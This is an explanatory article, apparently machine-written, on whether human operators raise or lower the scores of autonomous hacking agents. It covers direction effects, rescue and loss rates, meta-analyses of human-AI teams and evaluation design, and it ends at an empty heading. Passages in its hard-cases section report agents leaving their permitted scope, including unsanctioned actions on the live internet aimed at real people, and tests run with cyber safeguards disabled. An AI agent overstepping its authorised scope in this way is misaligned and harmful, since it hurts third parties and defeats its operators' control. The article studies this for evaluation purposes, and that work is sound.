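# When human supervision lowers the performance of autonomous hacking agents

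## Hacking agents, their operators and how success is scored

A hacking agent is a language model, equipped with tools, that plans and carries out security-testing or intrusion steps by itself. Security testers use these agents to look for weaknesses in networks they have permission to attack, and government institutes run them against simulated networks to learn how dangerous the newest models are. An agent's operator is the person who sets its goal and may approve, steer, correct or stop its work. Operators sometimes make an agent perform worse than it would alone, though they generally expect to improve its performance.

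In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people with penetration-testing experience the same agent, the same test network and eight hours, and awarded points for the weaknesses they demonstrated. The researchers also ran the agent once on the same budget with nobody directing it, and it scored 76 points from 22 findings. The people directing the agent averaged 65.95 points from 15.3 findings, with a median score of 56.5.

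A ten-point gap based on one run could be luck. More importantly, whether the operators held the agent back depends on what counts as success. The agent on its own never got past the outer zone of the network, whereas 13 of the 20 people produced findings on the internal machines behind it.

### Model, harness and budget

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools such as a command line, keeps its notes and calls it again after every step. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as plan, act, observe. The model reasons about what to try, the harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to decide what to do next. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its allowance of turns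 or money.

Both the model and the harness affect the score. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, one proprietary agent collected 4,900 of 7,700 points when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1,100 when it ran on the weaker Haiku 3.5. The harness also made a large difference with the stronger models. Agents that could install new tools and type into an ordinary terminal did much better than agents with a fixed toolset, which sometimes had only a non-interactive network tool for a puzzle that required interaction. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an agent is a test of its model and harness together. A comparison between an agent alone and an agent with an operator is therefore fair only if both use the same model and harness.

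The budget has to match too. Tang and colleagues allowed each agent three attempts per puzzle, with spending caps of $3, $5 and $10 when it ran on Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that cap and a deliberately simple harness understate what the models can do but keep results comparable over time. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and still expected more tokens to bring further gains. When a person joins in, the time an agent spends waiting for an answer counts against a time limit but not a token limit.

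### What the operator does

Whoever builds or runs an agent partly decides how much it does without its operator. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, therefore separate autonomy from capability, because a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They describe five roles for the user, in order of rising agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "operator" is the most hands-on of the five, whereas hacking research usually uses the word for anyone in charge of a run.

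In the least autonomous arrangement for hacking, the model suggests a command, and the operator types it in and pastes the result back. PentestGPT, an early tool, worked this way. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes this human relay as a bottleneck that a later framework, CAI, removed by running the commands itself. CAI also makes human oversight optional. Some people still relay commands by hand, though. An expert who reviewed chat logs for Tang and colleagues saw contestants acting as little more than an interface between the AI and the system under attack.

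An agent has some autonomy when it can run commands itself but needs the operator's approval before each one. (Feng and colleagues associate their approver role with more autonomy than this, presumably because they have in mind someone who leaves the planning to the agent and approves only occasional steps.) The agent has more autonomy when the operator lets it work for a while and then steers it by naming the next target, changing the method or supplying a fact the agent lacks. It has still more when the operator sets a goal and limits, then watches and steps in only if something looks wrong. It has the most when the operator starts the run and leaves.

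In all these arrangements, human direction means anything the operator does after the start that changes what the agent does or when it does it. A bare approval counts, since the agent had to wait for it. Silent watching and instructions written beforehand do not count. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) drew a similar line for a hacking contest. People in the autonomous category could start, monitor or stop a run but could not edit prompts or enter commands during it.

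In practice, operators shift between roles. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, all 20 people who directed the agent began by handing over the whole task, then kept intervening.

### Three kinds of test

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a set of security puzzles, each of which hides a secret text, the flag. Whoever breaks the puzzle can read the flag and submit it for points. The contest in Tang and colleagues' study had 17 new puzzles worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points according to difficulty. Xi and colleagues, who run a contest at the student cybersecurity event CSAW, write the solve score as

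S = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of puzzle i, and sᵢ is 1 if the submitted flag matches the true one and 0 otherwise. Verification is a comparison of two strings. A program does it instantly and there is nothing for judges to disagree about.

A matching flag doesn't show whether the model or the person steering it did the work. Xi and colleagues therefore required conversation logs and agent records, and gave no credit for a flag that appeared without the steps leading to it. A team's final place in their contest is also a poor guide to how much it hacked, because in 2025 the solve score made up only 30% of the rubric, against 50% for creativity and 20% for presentation.

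A penetration test is an authorised, open-ended attempt to find and demonstrate weaknesses in a system. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, distinguish it from a vulnerability assessment, which is usually automatic and does not exploit the weaknesses it lists. A penetration tester has no planted flag to find, and so must decide where to look, how far to follow a lead and when the evidence is good enough to report, while staying inside the part of the network that the owner has agreed to have tested.

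Scoring this takes people and judgement. Yu and colleagues split each report into candidate findings and merged repeats, treating two claims as one if they shared a target, a weak point and a result. They then checked every candidate against the recorded evidence. Two experts graded the severity of those that survived:

| Severity | Points | What the tester demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | Complete control of a target or its main function |
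| High | 5 | Substantial unauthorised access or exposure of sensitive data |
| Medium | 3 | Real impact, but limited in scope or privileges |
| Low | 2 | A minor weakness |
| Informational | 1 | Security information with no demonstrated impact |

The experts agreed on 115 of the 128 distinct findings, and a third expert helped resolve the rest. Most of the difficulty came earlier, in deciding which candidates counted as findings. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the 411 candidates from people who had used the agent and about a fifth of the 139 from people who had worked without AI, so the difficulty lies largely in the task itself. One agent's report described an account takeover although nobody had shown a successful login, and another submission attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine.

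A sum of severity points is also a poor measure of how deep an attacker got into a network. Ten medium findings in the outer zone earn 30 points, while complete control of three internal machines earns 24. This is how the agent in the opening case could outscore the average operator without getting near the internal machines. Yu and colleagues tracked depth separately, by counting the machines on which each person had a finding and noting whether any were internal.

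A cyber range is a simulated network in which researchers can safely test an intrusion of many steps. It most directly measures depth, or how far an agent gets. The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports how many steps an agent completes for a given number of tokens and how often it completes them all. In results from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. Unlike scoring by flags, this method gives credit for partial progress. However, the network was small and undefended, and the agent began with a foothold inside it.

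### Why a supervised score can mislead

Agents have improved quickly. Happe and colleagues describe the models of 2023 as mostly weak at hacking, and say that prototypes matched junior penetration testers once reasoning models arrived in 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat that trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled had solved the institute's hardest range without human help in every completed run.

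With agents this strong, it is no longer safe to assume that adding a person gives the upper bound on what an attacker could do. Many studies of misuse risk measure uplift on potentially harmful tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as the change in human capability or performance that AI access brings about. Uplift studies compare people with AI to people without it, and may never test the agent alone. On the scores in Yu and colleagues' trial, such a study would report a rise from 26.75 points without AI to 65.95 with it, but would miss the 76 points the agent scored alone.

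An evaluator who used the score of 65.95 to measure the threat would underestimate it, at least in points. An evaluation can also overstate the threat. If skilled operators found the way into the internal network, the results include progress that the agent might not make for a novice who starts a run and leaves it unattended. When an evaluation reports only one arrangement of agent and operator, readers cannot tell whether it understates or overstates the threat.

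### How common supervision is

Most practitioners supervise their agents. Besides running the trial, Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. About three-fifths had security jobs, and the median hands-on experience was three years. Of the 167, 159 had used language-model tools for penetration testing in the previous year. Only 8.8% of these users relied mainly on a chat interface. The rest mostly worked with agents of some kind, and 60 users said they usually set the goal and let the model choose and carry out the steps under supervision.

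Most users (86.8%) said their tools still required some human intervention. Of all users, 69.2% intervened at key decision points, 14.5% frequently and 3.1% continuously. Among the 60 who delegated whole goals, 46 still reported needing to intervene. These are users' opinions about what the tools require, and nobody checked whether the interventions helped. The sample is also narrow, because respondents volunteered through security communities and personal contacts, and 95.8% of responses came from IP addresses in mainland China.

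The survey then asked whether respondents would keep a person involved if an AI system could complete the full technical work of a penetration test alone, and 85.0% of all 167 said they would. Asked for up to two reasons, 65.5% of that group chose controlling risk and safety boundaries, 53.5% chose checking the results, and 40.8% chose making attack decisions and understanding the environment. The worry about boundaries has some basis in respondents' experience. Among those who delegated whole goals, 43.3% named actions outside the permitted scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems, a larger share than in any other group. People with these concerns would probably keep supervising an agent even if they knew that doing so meant fewer findings.

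## What it means for human direction to subtract

Three scores on the same task show whether an operator helped. Let H be the score of people working without AI, A the score of the agent working without direction, and T the score of the team, in which people like those behind H direct the agent behind A. Each is an expected value, an average over many runs and, where people take part, over many people. The differences between them have names:

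- T − H is the gain over people working alone. If it is positive, the team shows augmentation.
- T − max(H, A) is the gain over the better of the two members. A positive value is synergy, and a negative one is negative complementarity.
- T − A is the direction effect, the change that comes from adding a person to the agent. Human direction subtracts when this is negative.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation and synergy in the same way. It uses "negative synergy" only for a team that scores below both of its members, whereas a team shows negative complementarity if it scores below the better one.

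When the agent alone outscores the people alone, the direction effect equals T − max(H, A). The two measures differ when the people score higher. Suppose people alone score 80, the agent alone 60 and the team 70. The operators have raised the agent's score by ten points, but they would have scored ten points higher without it. A negative direction effect always implies negative complementarity, because a team that scores below the agent also scores below the better of the agent and the people.

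### Beating the human and losing to the agent

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's verdict before giving their own 69%. Seeing the verdict raised people's accuracy by 14 points but left it four points below the AI's, a shortfall that can't be measured without the AI-alone figure. When the experimenters used the same set-up for photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. The direction effect there was +17 points, and the combined score was nine points higher than that of people alone, who were more accurate than the AI on this task.

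The hotel-review pattern is typical. Vaccaro and colleagues found it on average across 106 experiments, as did *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to their review. The penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues also fits the pattern, at least when measured in points: augmentation was 39 points and the direction effect was −10 points.

Many studies never measure A, the agent's performance alone. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran a randomised trial with 157 people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial as a test of what AI access does for lower-skilled attackers, which is a question about T − H, the difference between the team's performance and the unaided human's. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, notes that in general an improvement over the unaided human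 establishes augmentation but cannot establish synergy.

A study can also lack a measurement of H, because people in "human" baselines increasingly have AI themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that some of its human scores may be too high for this reason. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, the human participants could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same model as the agent under test. Their result is therefore a team score. Subtracting the agent's own score from it gives something close to a direction effect, although the benchmark presents the difference as a comparison between human and machine.

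### Rescues and losses

The direction effect is a net figure, so it can be small even when human direction does a lot of good and a lot of harm. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, illustrate this with an invented set of 25 decisions. The AI alone gets 12 right. The team corrects six of the AI's 13 errors but spoils two of its correct answers, so it gets 16 right, a net gain of four decisions, or 16 percentage points.

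The same count works for pass-or-fail runs of a hacking agent. Say the agent alone succeeds with probability p. The rescue rate r is the chance that the operator turns a run the agent would have failed into a success. The loss rate l is the chance that the operator turns a run the agent would have completed into a failure. The team succeeds when the agent would have succeeded and the operator doesn't spoil the run, or when the agent would have failed and the operator rescues it:

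T = p(1 − l) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting A, which is simply p, leaves the direction effect:

T − A = (1 − p)r − pl

This is negative once p exceeds r / (r + l). Take an operator who rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils only 5% of working ones, so that r = 0.30 and l = 0.05:

| Agent alone (p) | Rescued, per 100 runs | Lost, per 100 runs | Direction effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 18 | 2 | +16 |
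| 0.70 | 9 | 3.5 | +5.5 |
| 0.86 | 4.2 | 4.3 | about 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | about −3 |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. At p = 0.95 there are 19 working runs for every failing one, so to break even the operator would have to be 19 times as likely to rescue a failing run as to spoil a working one. This operator is only six times as likely, which is more than enough at p = 0.40 but not enough at p = 0.95.

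Even with a perfect agent, the operator in the table can subtract at most five points, because l is 0.05. Losses this small are hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 900 runs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the three-point loss at p = 0.95, compared with about 150 for the 16-point gain at p = 0.40. A small trial that finds no significant difference with a strong agent is therefore weak evidence that operators do no harm.

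There is little evidence on whether such rates are realistic for hacking, but medicine offers some counts. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided. In one, endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with an AI that was right 73% of the time. The table implies that they rescued 42% of its errors and spoiled 5.5% of its correct answers, for a gain of about seven points over the AI. In another, radiologists read knee scans with an AI that was right 80% of the time. They rescued 66% of its errors but spoiled 20% of its correct answers, so their final accuracy was three points below the AI's. Their break-even point was an AI accuracy of about 77%, which this AI exceeded.

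Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version of the condition. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision never departs from an answer they share, the team achieves synergy if and only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. They warn of a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing or able to correct it.

### What the formula assumes

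The table holds r and l fixed as p rises, but in practice both probably change. As an agent improves, the runs it still fails are likely to be the hard ones, which an operator may not be able to rescue either. If r fell to 0.10 in the example, the break-even point would drop from 0.86 to 0.67. But operators may also interfere less with an agent that is clearly doing well. If l fell to 0.01 and r stayed at 0.30, the break-even point would rise to 0.97. So the formula alone can't show that stronger agents make direction harmful, because that depends on how fast r and l change, which has to be measured.

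Direction can help weak agents, at least, a great deal. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents in professional software, let people take over when they saw the agent going wrong. One weak model's success rate on one level of tasks rose from 6.7% to 66.7%. Whatever the loss rate was, that result requires a rescue rate between 64% and 71%. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists several other systems, mostly for web browsing and office work, in which agents with a person in the loop beat fully autonomous ones. It describes current agents as substantially deficient, which suggests that p was low in such settings, and the formula predicts gains when p is low.

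It is also hard to measure r and l, because they depend on what the agent would have done without the operator. The medical studies recorded the AI's answer before the clinician decided, but once an operator redirects a hacking agent, nobody can observe how that run would otherwise have gone. A randomised trial can still measure the net effect, by estimating A from one group of runs and T from another, but it can't determine r and l because many combinations of them fit the same two scores.

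Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how much such a trial can reveal about harm. In the notation used here, the share of all runs that the operator spoils is pl, and it must lie within these limits:

max(0, A − T) ≤ pl ≤ min(A, 1 − T)

For the operator in the table at p = 0.40, A is 0.40 and T is 0.56. The operator could have spoiled anywhere from zero to 40% of runs, so the loss rate l could be anything from zero to 100%. At p = 0.95, operators spoil between 3.25% and 8.25% of runs, which puts l between 3.4% and 8.7%. But the rescue rate could now be anything from zero to 100%, because there were so few failures to rescue. Trials with strong agents can measure losses reasonably well, and trials with weak agents can measure rescues.

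Kallus shows that grouping runs by features that predict success narrows the limits on how often human direction causes a failure. For hacking agents, the obvious feature is the puzzle itself. If an agent solves a puzzle in every one of many solo runs and a team fails on it, the agent would almost certainly have succeeded alone.

Some study designs can show rescues but not losses. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent in their contest to retry, with human guidance, the five puzzles it had failed. They solved two. The implied 40% rescue rate may be too high, since a retry without guidance might also have solved one of them. The loss rate is unknown because nobody intervened in the 12 puzzles the agent had already solved.

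### The argument that a team cannot do worse

There is a simple argument that the direction effect can never be negative. An operator who has nothing useful to add can leave the agent alone, and the team then scores what the agent would have scored. Written out, it runs:

1. An operator can always do nothing, in which case the run goes exactly as it would have gone without an operator.
2. Operators can tell when doing nothing is the best choice.
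3. The score that a study records for the team reflects the best choices open to its operators.
4. Therefore T is at least as large as A.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and decision theory has a version of the argument. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some private information and also receives a recommendation from an AI. The recommendation can't harm an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore it. For anyone else, the paper shows, the benefit equals the value of what the AI adds minus a penalty for using it badly, and the penalty can be larger. If the roles are exchanged, the direction effect is, analogously, the value of what only the operator knows minus the loss from the operator's mistakes in applying it. The first term is never negative, and the second is zero only for an ideal operator.

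The first premise is false for some interfaces. If the operator must type each command or approve each step, doing nothing stops the run. Approving every step immediately is the closest the operator can come to leaving the agent alone, and even that takes time. The premise holds much better for an agent that keeps working until somebody interrupts it.

The hotel-review experiment is a good test of the second premise because the first was true there. Participants saw the AI's answer and would have scored 73% by copying it every time, but they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also bad at judging when to trust it. The radiologists in the knee-scan study were experts, and they too could have adopted the AI's answer every time.

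A blanket policy of keeping out would spare the operator from having to judge each occasion well, but to choose it, the operator would have to know that p is above the break-even point for this agent on this kind of target. An operator facing an unfamiliar network rarely knows that, and watching the agent for longer may not help much. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people who seldom need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing, yet must be ready to step in at exactly the right moment.

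The third premise applies only to the best possible operator, who has perfect judgement, is free to abstain and so would never score below the agent. No study has such a participant. A trial's average reflects what its participants did, including their errors, their impatience and the leads they followed for too long.

The "do nothing" argument is still right that a real attacker can start an agent and walk away, which matters for misuse. An evaluator who wants an upper estimate of what an attacker could achieve should therefore measure both A and T and use the higher result. The argument wrongly implies that measuring T alone is enough.

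### Hard cases

Sometimes a team reports fewer findings than the agent but gets deeper into the network, as in the trial by Yu and colleagues. The definition still works if each measure of success has its own direction effect. In that trial, the effect was negative for points and positive for reaching the internal network.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) adds a score for technical complexity to a weight for severity for each weakness found, then sums the results into a single total. A difficult exploit counts for more than an easy one, which reduces the reward for collecting trivial findings. But whether human direction raises or lowers the total may depend on the weights, so researchers should fix the weights before they see the results and also report breadth and depth separately.

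The effect of direction is harder to judge when an operator stops an agent from leaving the permitted scope. Suppose an agent alone solves 80 of 100 tasks but goes out of scope to solve ten of those 80, and the operator's only intervention is to halt those ten runs. If every solve counts, the direction effect is −10 points. If only solves within the scope count, A and T are both 70 and the effect is zero. An authorised penetration test should clearly use the second count.

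AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 autonomous runs in its simulated networks. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) tests agents on 30 tasks that they can complete only by breaking the stated scope, with and without that scope in the instructions. Across eight models, the success rate without a scope ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and the rate of keeping to the scope ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. One model scored 10 points higher than another on success but 35.6 points higher on keeping to the scope, so adherence has to be measured separately from capability.

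The first count is the relevant one for a study of misuse, since a criminal has no client whose limits matter. A criminal would probably not have halted the run either. Careful professionals may therefore represent attackers poorly, and their stopping runs out of caution would make the agent look less dangerous than it is.

The comparison of a chat assistant with a full agent goes wrong for a different reason. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retested challenges that people with 2025 chatbots had attempted over eight hours, almost never solving the harder ones. Claude Code, with models available in April 2026, solved each challenge in under an hour. That is an important finding about access to hacking skill, but it isn't a direction effect, because the model and the harness changed along with the human role. The agents also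 had a little human help when a process hung. Even with the same model on both sides, the gap between a person with a chat assistant and an agent alone has two parts:

T(chat) − A = [T(agent) − A] + [T(chat) − T(agent)]

The first bracket is the direction effect, and the second is the performance lost by giving the person a chat window instead of an agent. Tang and colleagues found that autonomous agents outscored most contestants with a chat assistant, but that gap included both effects, and the contest results alone aren't enough to separate them.

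An operator who improves performance can seem to lower it if the agent working alone gets more attempts than the team. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. If the team has one attempt and a 56% chance of success, as in the first row of the table, the operator seems to lower the success rate by 22 points, but raises it by 16 when the agent also gets only one attempt. The 22-point gap will be smaller if the agent tends to fail the same tasks for the same reasons, since repeating them then helps less.

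Benchmarks differ in how they score repeated attempts. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research, used the best of three human attempts as its expert score, which raises that score. *AppSci-Bench* avoided this problem by comparing individual human attempts with the mean of three agent builds, but it counted only successful builds, which inflates the agent's score. The effect of extra attempts is still worth studying, because an attacker can run many agents at once but supervise only a few. A study that allows extra attempts for unsupervised agents should say that it compares uses of the attacker's time, because its result no longer isolates the effect of human direction on a run.

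### What a fair comparison holds equal

The only planned difference between the two arms should be whether a person can act after the run has started. Both arms must have the same model, model safeguards, harness, tools, network access, tasks, scope rules and number of attempts.

Both arms should begin from the same starting instructions, which are easy to overlook, and these should include any background the operators received. If an expert writes the prompt for the agent's solo run while each operator writes their own, T − A will include differences in prompt-writing as well as the effect of direction. Researchers who want to study prompt-writing can vary it separately. Both arms should also get the same housekeeping. For example, if a technician may restart a frozen process for the solo agent, the technician should be able to do so for the team.

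The cleanest design caps both time and tokens and reports each arm's use of both. The size of the limit can matter as much as whether the arms get the same one. In *PaperBench*, an OpenAI model led the human experts early, but they overtook it after 24 hours. A trial that stops at one fixed hour would miss a reversal like that, so it helps to record scores throughout.

Evaluators should run the agent alone several times, because a single run doesn't show how much its score varies. They should also give the operators a fair chance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to state how much time and what resources human participants had, and to disclose signs of poor motivation, because a weak human baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Untrained or bored operators would similarly make human direction look more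 harmful than it would be with capable operators. A trial should therefore assign people or tasks to the arms at random, give the operators practice with the harness, and have graders score the results without knowing which arm produced them.

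## What meta-analyses of human-AI teams found

Outside hacking, researchers have often scored people, an AI system and the two together on the same task. A meta-analysis converts the results of many such experiments to a common scale and averages them. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in Nature Human Behaviour found that teams did slightly worse on average than the better of their two members. Teams did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger member, but better than either member alone when the person was stronger.

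### The 2024 review

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for papers published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023, then followed the citations to and from each study they kept. They included papers in English that described an original experiment in which people and AI did a task together. Each paper also had to report numerical scores for the people alone, the AI alone and the combination, with enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers covered 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 effect sizes.

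The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. Hedges' g puts them on one scale by dividing the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores:

g = J × (team average − baseline average) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

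Human-AI teams had a pooled g of −0.23 relative to the better member of each team (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team scored at about the 41st percentile of the better member's scores. Converting g into points or solve rates requires knowing how widely scores vary on the task, so this figure alone doesn't give the expected loss in a hacking contest.

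The teams clearly outperformed people alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The supplement also compares the teams with the AI alone, which corresponds to the direction effect, and reports a pooled g of +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62). So the well-known negative result does not mean that adding a person to an AI usually made performance worse. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat the AI in 165 comparisons and fell below it in 150.

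### Who was stronger alone

The results vary a great deal with the type of task and with which member was better at it:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against better member (g) | Team against AI alone (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
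| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) |

The large figure of 2.20 means little, because a person who is much better than the AI can beat it by ignoring it. The 0.46 is more interesting because people in those experiments did better with the AI than without it, even though the AI was the weaker member.

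In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. The participants in the fake-review experiment were worse than the AI, and their final decisions were four percentage points less accurate than the AI's own. For every 100 reviews, they must have overturned four more correct verdicts than wrong ones. For example, if they fixed nine of the AI's 27 errors, they also overturned 13 of its 73 correct verdicts.

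Participants scored 69% on the reviews. They could have reached that score by choosing blindly, taking the AI's verdict on 78% of the reviews and using their own, which was right 55% of the time, on the rest. In the bird-photograph task, blind choosing would have given a score between the AI's 73% and the people's 81%. Participants scored 90%, so they evidently had some skill in choosing between the two answers.

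Teams did better on creation tasks, which asked for an open-ended response such as a text or a piece of code, than on decision tasks, where participants picked an option or gave a number. The difference between the two was significant, although the gain on creation tasks alone was not. The difference may have little to do with the open-ended work itself. On creation tasks, teams outperformed the AI by more (1.07) than they outperformed the people (0.52), which implies that the people were usually the stronger member. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so their results don't show whether teams did better because the work was open-ended or because the text generators of the time were weak.

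Some features that designers often add, including explanations of the AI's answers and statements of its confidence, made no significant difference. Expertise didn't either, as teams with and without expert participants both had a g of −0.23. Presumably the result depends on whether the participants are better than the particular AI, and experts aren't always better.

Only three experiments split the work between person and AI in advance. In one, the AI classified the images on which it predicted it would do better than a person and left the rest to a person. This scored 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results scored lower than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.5 against 5.8 out of 7).

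### Objections to the average

Results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result of any one of them. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in effect sizes to factors other than sampling error. They estimate that true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons.

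The choice of baseline also lowers the average a little, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how well the "better member" performs. This bias should be small wherever one member is clearly stronger.

Publication bias in favour of successful collaborations can't easily explain the average loss, because it would tilt the published record towards gains. Statistical tests showed no sign of such bias in the comparison with the better member. They did show it in the comparison with people alone, so the effect size of 0.64 is probably too high. Removing any single effect size, experiment or paper left the main result between −0.28 and −0.19.

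The referees raised other concerns, which Nature Human Behaviour published in its *Peer Review Information*. The first manuscript covered only 25 papers from a single year and reported new experiments in which people wrote web-page code with GPT-3. One referee doubted that these results would generalise. Vaccaro and colleagues then dropped the coding experiments and extended the search to several years.

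Another referee objected that an average doesn't capture the reason for keeping people involved, which is to catch rare but serious errors. An error rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, can cripple a software system, so supervision may be worth having even if it slows the AI down. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and recommended measures that weight errors by how much harm they do. The objection applies strongly to authorised penetration tests, where a client might give up several findings to prevent one attack on the wrong company. But the meta-analysis can't show that people do catch such errors, because many of its experiments recorded only overall accuracy.

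A third concern was the term "weak synergy", which the manuscript used for any improvement over a person working without AI. A referee wrote that Google and Word also help people in the way a strong AI helps a weaker person, and suggested "augmentation" instead, which the final paper uses.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They recoded all 74 studies and found that a typical one lasted a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice. Only 10 studies told participants which answers had been right.

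In those 10, the pooled g against the better member was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in the rest. The estimated difference was 0.34 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69), which is suggestive at best. The difference was larger among studies in which the AI explained its answers, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. However, only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

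If the argument is right, practice should also shrink the loss for hacking operators, though they get worse feedback than these participants did. Someone who sees the right answer to a fake-review question learns whether the AI was correct and whether overruling it was a mistake. An operator who redirects an agent doesn't learn whether its original plan would have worked. If the agent then captures the flag, the operator knows that the steering didn't ruin the run, but not whether it helped. Operators could learn more by also running the agent alone on the same practice puzzles.

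### Generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were not generative. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro said that generative AI was better suited to collaboration than earlier systems because people could draft, edit and rework material with it. Team performance may also have improved over time. The pooled g against the better member was −0.56 for studies from 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, then about zero for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023.

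The same team's *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, also found a shortfall. Its October 2026 run pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. In these, teams fell 0.35 below the better of the human or the AI alone (0.18 to 0.52), or 0.20 below once the researchers removed eight outlying experiments. The interval for the 0.35 loss overlaps the one from 2024, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown, but the possible improvement in the yearly figures hasn't clearly continued.

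Teams that divided the work between person and AI came closer to synergy than those that didn't (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a lead for future experiments.

AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of a sample of screening decisions and 83% of decisions about which papers to include. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose data it checked. This audit gives more assurance about the extracted numbers than about studies the agents may have missed. Because papers had to be peer-reviewed, many of the models in the sample are well behind current ones. Neither meta-analysis gives a separate figure for agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

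### Language models against the people using them

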